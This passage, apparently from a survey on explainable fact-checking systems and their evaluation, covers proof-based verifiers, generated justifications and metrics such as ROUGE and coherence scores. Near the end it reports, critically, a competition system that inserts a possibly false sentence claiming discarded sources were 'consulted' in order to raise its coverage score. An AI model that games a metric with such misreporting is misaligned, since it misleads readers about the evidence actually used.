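SaGP was tested on FEVEROUS, whose evidence includes table cells as well as sentences. Each claim came with 20 pieces of evidence, of which people had marked about four on average. Without training on the marked evidence, SaGP reached 85.2% accuracy, close to the original model's 85.6%, and a rationale F1 of 80.1. It got the verdict right and found at least one marked piece for 82.9% of claims, but found all of them for only 41.2%. Readers would therefore often see a correct verdict with some of the evidence missing.

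A two-sentence version of Glockner and colleagues' model did very badly on the same data, with 52.9% accuracy and a rationale F1 of 18.8. The comparison is a little unfair, since two sentences can't cover four pieces of evidence, but it does show how much the earlier result depended on FEVER's simple claims.

The nodes SaGP keeps don't fully show what its verdict used, because they may already contain information from dropped nodes when the system selects them. Weakening the connections between nodes limits this. On average, SaGP removed about 367 of 420 connections, which lowered accuracy by about two points.

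The same group's next system, CURE, chooses words as well as sentences. In *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023) freeze a trained verification model. They then train two small networks, one to mask words and one to mask sentences, so that the frozen model's output changes as little as possible. Another training term discourages the word network from keeping words in sentences that the sentence network drops. On LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of political claims, the frozen model was 83.1% accurate on the full input and 82.1% accurate on the parts CURE kept.

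CURE explains a verdict that the frozen model has already reached from the full input, so the result shows only that the remaining words are usually enough for the model to reach the same verdict.

### A proof that determines the verdict

ProoFVer replaces the selected sentence with a proof. As introduced earlier, this proof is a sequence of relations between claim and evidence spans. A finite automaton, which moves between states by fixed rules, turns the sequence into a verdict. It has one state per verdict and starts at "supported".

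| Relation | What it means | Example (claim / evidence) | From "supported", go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The spans mean the same | "opened to traffic" / "opened to traffic" | Supported |
| Forward entailment | The evidence is more specific and implies the claim | "in the 1930s" / "in May 1934" | Supported |
| Reverse entailment | The claim is more specific than the evidence | "in May 1934" / "in 1934" | Not enough information |
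| Negation | One holds exactly when the other does not | "did not open" / "opened" | Refuted |
| Alternation | Both cannot hold, but both can fail | "in 1932" / "in May 1934" | Refuted |
| Independence | None of the above | "is painted green" / "opened to traffic" | Not enough information |

From "refuted", an equivalence leaves the state unchanged, a negation returns the automaton to "supported", and an alternation moves it to "not enough information", which it never leaves.

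A language model writes the proof from left to right, and the software restricts what it can write at each point. Inside curly brackets it can copy only the next words of the claim, and inside square brackets it can copy only words from the evidence. It must then choose a relation. The model therefore can't invent evidence, though it can choose the wrong relation.

Take the true claim "The Tarnholt Bridge did not open to traffic in 1932", with the same evidence as before:

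1. {The Tarnholt Bridge} [The Tarnholt Bridge] equivalence. The state stays at "supported".
2. {did not open to traffic} [opened to traffic] negation. The state moves to "refuted".
3. {in 1932} [in May 1934] alternation. The state moves to "not enough information".

The verdict is wrong even though every relation is correct. The evidence supports the claim, since a bridge that opened in 1934 did not open in 1932, but the automaton combines the relations without accounting for how the spans fit together in the sentence.

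Krishna and colleagues report failures of this kind. For the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", ProoFVer marked two negations, which cancelled out, and returned "supported". For the claim that a song "is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh", it gave the same proof as it would without the word "mistakenly". In both cases a reader can find the faulty step in the proof, which is an advantage over a label alone.

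The weak point is the source of the relations. FEVER has no proofs to learn from, so Krishna and colleagues generated them with rules, a paraphrase database and two knowledge bases. Where several sequences of relations were possible, they discarded those that led to the wrong verdict, which does not guarantee that every step in the remaining sequences is right. They then chose among these using FEVER's records of how annotators had altered each claim. Without this last step, accuracy on FEVER's development set fell from 80.2% to 58.3%.

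On FEVER's test set, ProoFVer reached 79.3% accuracy with three labels, compared with 76.0% for the best comparison system using the same retrieved evidence. Adding irrelevant evidence changed its verdicts in 6.2% of cases, compared with 9.4% to 12.4% for the three comparison systems.

### Choosing the relations with questions

*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) kept the automaton but changed how the system chooses relations. For each pair of spans, a language model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Does 'in 1932' exclude 'in May 1934'?" The system picks the relation with the most probable "yes", or independence if every answer is "no". This method needs far less training data. With 32 annotated claims, QA-NatVer reached 64.0% accuracy on FEVER, or 70.3% with a stronger language model. ProoFVer reached 36.2% when trained on the same 32 claims, barely better than guessing among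 three labels, and 78.5% when trained on all of FEVER.

QA-NatVer also tries merging neighbouring spans, which could produce the right verdict on the negated claim about the bridge. If the system compares "did not open to traffic in 1932" as a whole with "opened to traffic in May 1934", the relation is forward entailment and the verdict is "supported".

Merging produces many possible proofs, so the system has to choose one. It scores each proof $P$ as

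$$\text{score}(P) = s_p + s_v$$

where $s_p$ averages the model's scores for the individual relations. The second term, $s_v$, comes from asking the language model about the whole claim and all the evidence at once. It is the model's score for the verdict that the proof leads to. When two proofs lead to different verdicts, a judgement that appears nowhere in either proof can decide between them. Removing $s_v$ lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 60.3%, so it does affect verdicts. The displayed proof still leads to the verdict, but the system may have chosen that proof because it already favoured the verdict.

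Aly and colleagues had people check 114 relations in proofs for 20 claims. QA-NatVer's relations were correct in 87.8% of cases and ProoFVer's in 63.4%, although the fully trained ProoFVer predicts verdicts more accurately. ProoFVer even chose the wrong relation in about 16% of cases where the two spans were identical. Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts from its noisy training proofs and reached the right verdict through wrong steps.

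Those wrong steps still determined ProoFVer's verdicts, so its proofs were faithful in a narrow sense, even though they were bad arguments. The errors seemed to matter little to readers, who rated the plausibility of ProoFVer's proofs at 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.61 for QA-NatVer's.

### Programs and graphs built by large models

Natural logic can't do arithmetic or handle ranges of dates, and many real claims need one or the other. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProgramFC, in which a large language model writes a short program for each claim and separate components carry out the steps. For the claim about the riots, a program could find the county where they took place, find the most populous county and compare the two. Pan and colleagues report that ProgramFC outperformed seven other systems on two datasets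 and that the programs helped people with debugging.

Because the system runs the program, the verdict depends on the program's steps. A displayed program is therefore better evidence of the process than a description written afterwards. But it only shows how the system divided up the work. If a step checks a simple statement against the evidence, the component that does the checking can have the same hidden shortcuts as any other classifier.

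A 2026 system puts more structure into the process and less of it into the final decision. Lourenço, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *KG-CRAFT*, use language models for every stage:

1. A model extracts a knowledge graph from the claim and a set of reports about it. The graph consists of triples, such as (Tarnholt Bridge, opened in, 1932).
2. The system replaces one part of a triple from the claim with something of the same type from the graph, and forms a question. For the bridge, this could be "Why 1932 rather than 1934?"
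3. It ranks the questions, favouring ones that are relevant and different from each other, and keeps five.
4. A model answers each question from the reports and condenses the answers into one paragraph.
5. A model receives the claim and that paragraph, and returns the verdict.

With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, KG-CRAFT scored an F1 of 73.9 on LIAR-RAW, a set of political claims with six possible labels. The same model scored 31.4 when it received the claim and the reports directly. On RAWFC, which has three labels, the scores were 81.6 with KG-CRAFT and 54.1 without it.

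The last model never receives the graph, the questions or the reports, so the graph can't show a reader what the verdict was based on. The summary is more likely to show this, and there is good evidence that it affects the verdict. When Lourenço and colleagues had a language model write the questions without the graph, F1 on LIAR-RAW fell to 29.7, so a different summary led to very different verdicts. The number of questions mattered much less. On a two-label version of the data, going from one question to ten raised F1 by about three points.

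Still, the last model could combine the summary with what it learned in training about a well-known political claim. The model that writes the summary also receives the claim, so it could choose a verdict first and slant the summary towards it. Lourenço and colleagues did not check the quality of the graphs, and they acknowledge that the decision process "remains difficult to audit". They leave generating explanations from the summaries to future work.

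### Why better scores don't settle the matter

Accuracy on Symmetric FEVER comes closest to testing whether these systems use their evidence. ProoFVer scored 81.7% there without extra training, 13 points above the next-best system in Krishna and colleagues' comparison. But DeBERTa, an ordinary classifier that produces no proof, scored 83.1% after Aly and colleagues trained it on general inference data and 32 FEVER claims. A system can therefore resist this shortcut without an explanation, so a good score doesn't show that the explanation is the reason.

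Scores that combine the label with the evidence can give a system credit even when it didn't use the evidence to choose the label. Returning "refuted" and displaying the sentence about May 1934 counts as a success even if the system based the label on the year in the claim and chose the sentence only because it shared the most words with the claim.

Editing the proof wouldn't help either. Changing "alternation" to "equivalence" in ProoFVer's proof for the original bridge claim always changes the verdict, because the automaton derives the verdict from the proof. Only a change to the evidence, such as replacing "May 1934" with "May 1932", can test whether the network chose "alternation" because of the evidence.

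## Building models that write a justification

Unlike proofs, written justifications already exist in large numbers, because fact-checking organisations publish them with their verdicts. This gives researchers plenty of training examples, but the examples record the reasons human fact-checkers had for their own verdicts.

### Summarising a fact-checker's article

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, treated writing a justification as summarisation. They used LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 claims that PolitiFact had checked. PolitiFact's articles set out the findings, and many close with a short justification of the rating. LIAR-PLUS stores the justifications, which average 89 words, separately from the articles, which average 904. It also leaves out any sentence of the justification that states the rating, since a model could otherwise copy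 the rating from it.

Despite the paper's title, the model doesn't compose any text. It copies four sentences from the article:

1. For each training article, a program picks the four sentences with the best ROUGE-2 score against the human justification. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. These four become the target sentences.
2. A small version of BERT receives the claim and the article and learns to give the target sentences high scores.
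3. For a new claim, the model returns the four highest-scoring sentences.

A second network predicts one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", from the same text. Atanasova and colleagues first trained the two networks separately. They then built a joint version, in which the networks exchange information through cross-stitch layers. Write $h_E$ for the numbers the explanation network has computed at such a layer and $h_F$ for those of the verdict network. The layer replaces each with a mixture of both:

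$$\tilde{h}_E = \alpha_{EE}\, h_E + \alpha_{EF}\, h_F, \qquad \tilde{h}_F = \alpha_{FE}\, h_E + \alpha_{FF}\, h_F$$

The model learns the $\alpha$ weights during training. If $\alpha_{EF}$ and $\alpha_{FE}$ were zero, the two tasks would exchange nothing here. Training minimises a single loss for both tasks:

$$L = 0.9\, H(p^E, y^E) + 0.1\, H(p^F, y^F)$$

$H$ is cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The first term compares the sentence scores $p^E$ with the target sentences $y^E$, and the second compares the predicted rating $p^F$ with PolitiFact's rating $y^F$.

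The joint model produces the rating and the four sentences at the same time. It can use the whole article to predict the rating, so the rating may not depend on those four sentences. Atanasova and colleagues measured how closely the sentences resembled human justifications and asked people to judge them, but they didn't test whether the rating depended on the sentences.

Joint training improved the verdicts slightly but made the explanations less like the human ones. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, rose from 0.313 to 0.323. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, fell from 31.58 to 30.93. For comparison, the first four sentences of the article scored 24.38, and the target sentences scored 39.26, roughly the highest score that copying sentences from the article can reach.

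Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the joint model had begun to favour sentences that matter for the rating over sentences that resemble the justification. In one example, the claim is that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The separately trained model mostly chose sentences that repeat the claim, while the joint model included one giving the number of cancelled trials, 699,924, which is slightly more than half. The joint model still got lower ROUGE scores, because the human justification does little more than restate the claim.

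### What the judges preferred

Three annotators ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims without knowing where the explanations came from. They could give tied ranks, and a lower mean rank is better.

| Criterion | Human justification | Trained separately | Trained jointly | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the important points | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| No redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
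| No contradiction | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.10 |
| Overall quality | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.67. The judges preferred the joint model on coverage and overall quality, but their agreement was only weak. The results on the other two criteria are no reason to prefer it.

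In a second test, two annotators judged from each explanation whether the claim was true or false. Both were right for 40.3% of PolitiFact's own justifications, 30.0% of the joint model's explanations and 23.7% of the separate model's. The joint model again did better than the separate one, but annotators often disagreed about the verdict even when they read PolitiFact's text, which was shown without the sentences that name the rating.

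Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated the coverage ranking with three new judges, all doctoral students in language technology. The mean ranks were 1.58 for the human justifications, 1.83 for the joint model and 2.03 for the separate one, with an alpha of 0.35. All three judges ranked the joint model ahead of the separate one, though one did so by only 0.03. Another judge ranked the joint model above the human text. The new rankings correlated moderately with the old ones (Spearman correlation of 0.52). Because the new judges ranked the same outputs for the same 40 claims, the result shows that other people share the preference, but not that it would hold for other claims.

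### Doing without the article

Fact-checkers write an article only after they have checked the claim, so a system that summarises the article can't help with a claim nobody has checked. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, call the set-up unrealistic for this reason. The article also contains reporting that the system could not have done. One article in LIAR-PLUS checks the claim that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. The fact-checker interviewed three scientists, who said that a spill's impact has little to do with its volume. A model can copy that statement into its explanation, but it has no such interviews to draw on for a new claim.

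Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, still used the article as input but had a language model write new text from it. They also removed the LIAR-PLUS justifications that were only the last five sentences of the article, which left 6,451 claims, about half the original number. Many of the "human justifications" in the 2020 study may therefore never have been meant as justifications.

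The system first selects the sentences most similar to the claim. A summarising model, fine-tuned on human justifications, then writes a justification from the claim and those sentences. This second step can add a point that the selected sentences miss. For a claim that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths in the UK, the selected sentences repeated the claim and gave the official count of deaths after vaccination. The generated justification explained that a death reported after vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it, although it began by calling the claim "technically correct".

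The system's text often includes a verdict, even though its task isn't to predict one. PolitiFact's justifications usually end with a sentence such as "We rate this claim False", and the model learned to write similar endings. Russo and colleagues report that it occasionally rated a true statement as false because "We rate this claim False" was so common in its training data.

They tested only how closely the output resembled human text, using ROUGE, and they note that this score is easy to inflate. PolitiFact's justifications tend to quote the claim, so a reply consisting of "It is not true that" followed by the claim would score well without explaining anything.

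In 2020, Stammbach and Ash had already generated explanations without using the article. They gave the language model GPT-3 claims from FEVER, retrieved evidence and a few worked examples, and it wrote short summaries of how the evidence related to each claim. They published the results as a dataset called e-FEVER. They also used the summaries as evidence for predicting verdicts, so each summary was written before the verdict was predicted.

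Truong and Tian describe JustiLM, a system by Zeng and Gao that writes justifications of real-world claims from retrieved documents. JustiLM uses the fact-checker's article only as an extra signal during training, so it doesn't need one for a new claim. Truong and Tian's own task still depends partly on professional fact-checkers, because its system receives the documents they cited, and choosing those documents is a large part of fact-checking.

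Prompted language models can search for evidence themselves. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3 models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims, with the top ten web search results for each, in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025). They excluded well-known fact-checking sites and any result that mentioned a fact-check. Each model wrote step-by-step reasoning, then a verdict, then a short explanation.

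With the best 70-billion-parameter model and five labels, the search results raised macro F1 from 0.314 to 0.351. They also improved TIGERScore, an automatic measure of text quality, from −2.36 to −1.69. TIGERScore uses a language model trained to find errors and deduct points for them. Sahitaj and colleagues did not test faithfulness or readers' opinions. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), a survey, describes a similar trade-off in other work, where retrieval can improve grounding but may make explanations more sensitive to irrelevant text.

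Excluding fact-checks doesn't remove everything that gives the answer away. One claim, from a June 2017 *New York Times* editorial, is that a map from Sarah Palin's political committee had incited a shooting. Sahitaj and colleagues show three search results for it, all from later dates, and one reports the newspaper's correction. The model's explanation cites that correction, which hadn't been made when the editorial appeared.

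### Arguing both sides before the verdict

Kumar, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the fact-checking performance of language models*, built a system that writes a justification for each side and passes both to the model that decides:

1. A language model labels every evidence sentence as supporting or refuting the claim.
2. The same model writes a supporting justification from the first group and a refuting one from the second. If a group is empty, it writes from what it learned in training.
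3. A fine-tuned classifier receives the claim and both justifications and returns the verdict.

For the Tarnholt Bridge, the supporting text might give 1929 as the start of construction, which fits an opening in 1932. The refuting text would give the opening date as May 1934.

Two earlier systems worked along similar lines. L-Defense also wrote an explanation for each side, but only from the evidence sentences that another model ranked highest. RAFTS, the system in *Retrieval Augmented Fact Verification by Synthesizing Contrastive Arguments* (2024), derives supporting and opposing arguments from retrieved documents without sorting the evidence first. The best macro F1 that Kumar and colleagues list for earlier systems is 0.42 on LIAR-RAW and 0.61 on RAWFC. Their own system reached 0.54 and 0.88. (KG-CRAFT has since done better on the first and worse on the second.)

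They also retrained the classifier with parts of its input missing:

| What the verdict model receives | LIAR-RAW | RAWFC |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and both justifications | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Claim and refuting justification | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Claim and supporting justification | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claim only | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The justifications carry information that the classifier uses. But, as with ThinknCheck, comparing separately trained models can't show what determined a particular verdict.

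It's also unclear what kind of information the classifier takes from the justifications. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same kind of justifications to Llama without training it for the task, macro F1 was 0.13 on LIAR-RAW and 0.35 on RAWFC, compared with 0.20 and 0.54 when they gave it the evidence directly. Training may have taught the classifier to pick up signs of the language model's own verdict in the justifications it wrote. For one "pants on fire" claim, the supporting justification was full of repetition and chatbot phrases such as offers of further help, while the refuting one stated confidently that the claim lacked merit. A classifier could get the right label from that contrast without comparing any facts. In that case, the language model would have determined the label while writing the justifications, and the two-sided format would hide this.

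Another problem is that the model must have written many of these justifications from memory, because most claims in LIAR-RAW come with no evidence sentences. Its training data may also have included PolitiFact's verdicts.

Kumar and colleagues didn't test grounding directly, and their ablation is the closest they came to testing faithfulness. To evaluate the explanations, they joined the justifications for and against the claim, measured their overlap with human text, and had five language models, but no people, rate them. A reader would get both justifications but no explanation of why the verdict favored one.

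### Debating the wording

Debate can also serve to correct a justification. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, use "faithful" to mean grounded, and their method, MADR, looks for statements that the evidence doesn't support. It gives several copies of a language model different roles:

1. One copy writes an explanation from the claim and the evidence.
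2. Two debaters look for errors. One has a list of error types, such as wrong names, invented events and overgeneralisation, and the other works without the list.
3. Each debater receives the other's comments and revises its own.
4. A judge decides whether the two agree. If they don't, the debate continues up to a fixed number of rounds.
5. A refiner rewrites the explanation using the final comments from both.

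The debate in MADR concerns only the text of the explanation and never changes the verdict. The verdict appears to be set before the explanation is written, because the instructions to human raters list a label among the inputs used for each explanation. MADR therefore addresses whether an explanation is grounded in the evidence, but not whether it is faithful to how the verdict was reached.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old, on political claims that need several pieces of evidence. Human raters checked 20 explanations from each method and found no errors in six from MADR, four from a plain prompt, and one from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. Total errors fell from 25 with the plain prompt to 17 with MADR. MADR produced only two more error-free explanations than the plain prompt, which is weak evidence that debate helps.

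Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo grade the explanations with G-Eval, which uses a language model to score text against written criteria. Explanations from every method averaged at least 4.7 out of 5, although the human raters had found errors in most of them. The automatic and human judgements were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.008 and 0.150, where 1 means the same ranking.

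High scores from the same kind of grading are therefore weak evidence without a human check. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports G-Eval scores between 85 and 95 for justifications of French and German claims. The models received the verdict in advance and were told to reach a conclusion consistent with it.

### Writing after the verdict

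Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, built a system in 2025 that exposes most of its intermediate steps:

1. A language model writes ten yes-or-no questions, five on the assumption that the claim is true and five on the assumption that it is false.
2. The system searches the web for each question. It leaves out fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim.
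3. It condenses the results for each question into a short explanation.
4. A language model answers each question "yes", "no" or "unverified" from that explanation.
5. A classifier receives six numbers, which are the counts of each answer in each set of five, and returns the verdict.
6. A language model receives the questions, the explanations and the verdict, and writes an article. The system then shortens this into a summary.

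Journalists can inspect the questions and answers, which are far more informative than a label. But the article can still misrepresent the decision. For the bridge, it would probably give the opening in May 1934 as the reason for "refuted". The classifier receives only the totals, not the date, and the answer about the opening date counts no more in them than any other answer in its set. The verdict could therefore change if the other answers changed, even if the opening date stayed the same.

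On political claims, the system's verdict was correct or one step away on the rating scale 80% of the time, compared with 68% for an earlier system. Altoe and colleagues had 103 journalists rate the process and the summaries. In 85.7% of the ratings, the journalists said the summary supported the verdict at least adequately. This measures plausibility, but the researchers did not test whether the summary reflected what influenced the classifier.

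Other systems don't predict a verdict. Truong and Tian's 2026 system writes a full article to justify a rating that a human fact-checker has already assigned. It discards sources that are empty or have little in common with the claim, selects sentences from the rest and gives them to a small Llama model with the rating. Finally, a program repairs the citations. Truong and Tian also describe QRAFT, which uses separate planning, writing and editing agents. QRAFT beat JustiLM on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers still preferred articles written by people.

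The competition that Truong and Tian entered scored articles on whether they entailed the human-written one, how accurately and completely they cited their sources, and how much of the evidence they covered. These measures assess resemblance to the human-written article and partly check grounding, but none tests faithfulness. Truong and Tian's system came third of nine, with an average score of 0.428 against 0.272 for the organisers' baseline. Nearly all the gain came from coverage, where it scored 0.902 against 0.329.

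Part of that coverage came from sources the writing model never received. The program automatically adds a sentence to the article saying that the discarded sources "were consulted but could not be accessed". Truong and Tian acknowledge that the sentence is there to raise the score and doesn't reflect any real use of the sources. It can also be false, because the system opens some documents and then discards them as too dissimilar to the claim, but the competition's scoring still rewards it.

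## Comparing explanations with human ones and with the evidence

Most researchers evaluate a written justification by comparing it with one that a fact-checker wrote, or by checking it against the evidence. Both approaches take little effort because they need only the finished text, not another run of the model.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE, the usual score, compares a generated text with a human reference text by single words (ROUGE-1), adjacent pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest shared sequence, with gaps allowed (ROUGE-L). If $m$ units match, the reference has $r$ units and the generated text has $g$, recall is $m/r$, precision is $m/g$, and the F1 score combines them:

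$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{r+g}$$

Papers often multiply the result by 100. Suppose a fact-checker explained the bridge verdict in 15 words: "The claim has the wrong year. The bridge opened in May 1934, not in 1932." Ignoring case and punctuation, two other explanations would score as follows:

| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "Sentence 2 dates the opening to 1934, two years later than claimed." | 15 | 0 | 15 |
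| Wrong: "The claim has the right year. The bridge opened in May 1932, not in 1934." | 93 | 64 | 80 |

The correct explanation cites its source but shares only "the" and "1934" with the reference. The incorrect explanation swaps the two years and changes "wrong" to "right", so 14 of its 15 words match the reference.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. If the reference has embeddings $x_i$ and the generated text has embeddings $y_j$, recall is

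$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

Precision is the same average taken over the generated words. Matching words by similarity helps the correct explanation, because "opening" scores well for resembling "opened". It barely penalises the wrong one, because 1932 and 1934 appear in similar contexts and usually have similar embeddings. *Assessment of Transformer-Based Encoder-Decoder Model for Human-Like Summarization* (2024) found that both scores missed factual errors in news summaries, though it compared the scores with human ratings on only seven summaries.

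Both scores also depend on style. *DEFAME* (2024) describes a fact-checking system whose prompt originally contained no sample justification. Adding one raised its ROUGE-L score from 18.72 to 25.37, above the 24.83 of the best competitor, which had been fine-tuned on human texts. The paper attributes this gain to shortcomings of the metrics rather than to much better explanations.

Russo and colleagues trained a model on PolitiFact's justifications and tested it on the much shorter ones from Full Fact, a British organisation. It scored 28.6 on ROUGE-1, compared with 35.5 for the same model trained on Full Fact's own texts, a difference the researchers attribute to style. Full Fact wrote a single sentence about the claim that university applications had fallen by 4%, while the model trained on PolitiFact confirmed the figure, gave a reason for the fall and added a PolitiFact-style rating.

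People may therefore prefer a system that scores badly on automatic metrics. *Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on health claims. Vicuna-13B, a small open model fine-tuned on human explanations, scored 27 on ROUGE-L, while GPT-4, given no examples, scored 16. Yet GPT-4 did very well when five annotators judged the explanations for consistency, missing information and other qualities. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic text scores, found that many studies report either no correlation or an inconsistent correlation between these scores and human judgement.

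Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, trained a model to predict crowd workers' ratings of explanations. Its predictions correlated with the workers' ratings at about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, on whether an explanation contradicted itself or contained invented material. These qualities were more objective than others they tested, such as how convincing the explanation was.

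### PUBHEALTH and its coherence measures

Zarharan and colleagues took their claims from PUBHEALTH, a dataset of 11,832 health claims. Kotonya and Toni (2020) collected these claims from fact-checking and news sites for *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*. Each claim has an article, one of four labels (true, false, mixture or unproven) and a short text by a journalist that serves as the reference explanation.

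Some of those texts explain very little. About two-thirds of the true claims are headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press, which Kotonya and Toni labelled true because the outlets are reputable. The reference explanation for a headline is the summary of the news story. For the claim that the public had been warned of possible measles exposure in Pennsylvania, the summary repeats that health authorities are warning the public about it. Scoring against such a reference would penalize a model for giving actual reasons.

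Kotonya and Toni's system uses separate models for the label and the explanation. One model picks the five sentences of the article closest to the claim and predicts the label from them. The other summarises the article. The two outputs can therefore disagree, a problem Kotonya and Toni leave to future work.

They trained one version of the summariser on health claims and another on other topics. The health version had a slightly higher ROUGE-L, 26.99 against 26.27, while copying the article's first three sentences scored 24.18. One test claim was that under Obamacare, Medicare would cover hospital patients aged 76 and over only if their primary care physician had admitted them. The lower-scoring version correctly explained that nothing in the law requires this. The higher-scoring one wrote that the law "does not require Medicare to admit patients to a hospital", which makes no sense because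 Medicare is an insurance programme.

To measure more than overlap, Kotonya and Toni defined three properties using textual entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Let $C$ be the claim, $e_1, \dots, e_N$ the sentences of the explanation, $\models$ "entails" and $\neg$ "not":

- **Strong global coherence.** Every sentence entails the claim: $e_i \models C$ for all $i$.
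- **Weak global coherence.** No sentence contradicts the claim: $e_i \not\models \neg C$ for all $i$.
- **Local coherence.** No two sentences contradict each other: $e_i \not\models \neg e_j$ for all $i, j$.

These definitions suit true claims, but a good explanation of a false claim has to contradict it. Kotonya and Toni therefore count contradictions as neutral when the label is "false". Under that rule, no explanation of a false claim can fail weak global coherence, and one that refutes the claim can't have strong global coherence. The single sentence "The Tarnholt Bridge opened to traffic in May 1932" would pass all three tests as an explanation of the label "false", although it supports the opposite label. The measures also don't take the evidence into account, so they can't show whether an explanation is grounded in it.

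Five people judged explanations for 25 claims, and entailment models judged the whole test set. The table gives the percentage of explanations with each property, first according to people and then according to RoBERTa, one of the entailment models.

| Source of the explanations | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.8 / 2.7 | 98.4 / 87.5 | 65.6 / 54.8 |
| Summariser trained on other topics | 53.6 / 0.7 | 88.8 / 84.6 | 58.1 / 50.2 |
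| Summariser trained on health claims | 60.4 / 2.5 | 76.8 / 84.0 | 59.3 / 62.4 |

Kotonya and Toni conclude that entailment models approximate people poorly on strong global coherence but reliably on the other two properties. The second conclusion is overstated, because the percentages come from different sets of claims and similar averages don't show agreement on individual explanations. People also found the journalists' texts the most locally coherent, while RoBERTa ranked the health-trained summariser first. The people didn't agree much among themselves (kappa between 0.06 and 0.48).

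### Hiding citations and asking a judge to restore them

Checking an explanation directly against the evidence requires no human reference text. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, did this for 100 political claims from a dataset called PolitiHop:

1. A language model receives the claim, the correct verdict and a selection of numbered evidence passages. It writes an explanation that cites the passages.
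2. The researchers choose one passage and delete the citations to it.
3. A judge, either a person or a model, reads that passage and marks every sentence of the explanation that should cite it.
4. The researchers compare the marked sentences with those that originally cited the passage.

If $T$ is the set of sentences that cited the passage and $M$ is the set the judge marked, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|T|}$$

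For example, an explanation might read "The claim has the wrong year. The bridge opened in May 1934 [2]. Construction began in 1929 [1]." With the [2] hidden, a judge who marks only the second sentence gets an F1 of 1. Marking the first sentence as well halves the precision and lowers F1 to 0.67. If the model had wrongly cited the sentence about daily traffic for the opening date, the judge would find no match for it, and the score would be 0.

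The method can still miss false statements. If the explanation wrongly gave the opening date as May 1932 and cited sentence 2, many judges would restore the citation correctly, because both sentences are about the opening.

PolitiHop contains no human-written explanations, so Xing and colleagues instead varied whether people or the model selected the evidence. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the F1 score with passages selected by people, and the second is the score with passages selected by the model. All three models are now several generations old.

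| Model writing the explanation | People as judges, one passage per claim | GPT-4 as judge, one passage per claim | GPT-4 as judge, every passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.40 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that evidence chosen by people leads to better explanations, but this conclusion rests on their automatic judges. On the same sample of GPT-4's explanations, all six language models that served as judges preferred those based on passages chosen by people, while human judges gave higher scores to those based on passages GPT-4 had chosen. The models also chose more passages than people did (about five per claim for GPT-4, against three), so there were more citations to get right.

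The choice of judge made an even bigger difference to the share of explanations whose citations were all accurate, which Xing and colleagues defined as an F1 of at least 0.6. For GPT-4's explanations based on human-chosen evidence, the share was 31% with GPT-4 as judge, 66% with GPT-3.5 and 19% with Mistral, a small open model.

GPT-4's judgments agreed most closely with people's, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65. The other language models reached between 0.51 and 0.59, and two entailment models reached only 0.34 and 0.29. An entailment model receives one sentence of the explanation at a time, so it can't resolve what "it" refers to in "It opened two years later". All these figures are somewhat too high because Xing and colleagues treated every wrongly marked sentence as the same answer, so a model and a person who made different mistakes could count as agreeing.

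People also rated each explanation's helpfulness from 0 to 100. With human-chosen evidence, GPT-3.5's explanations averaged 72 and GPT-4's 67, although GPT-4 cited its sources more accurately. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor guide to how well an explanation is grounded in the evidence.

### Comparing the reasoning with an expert's

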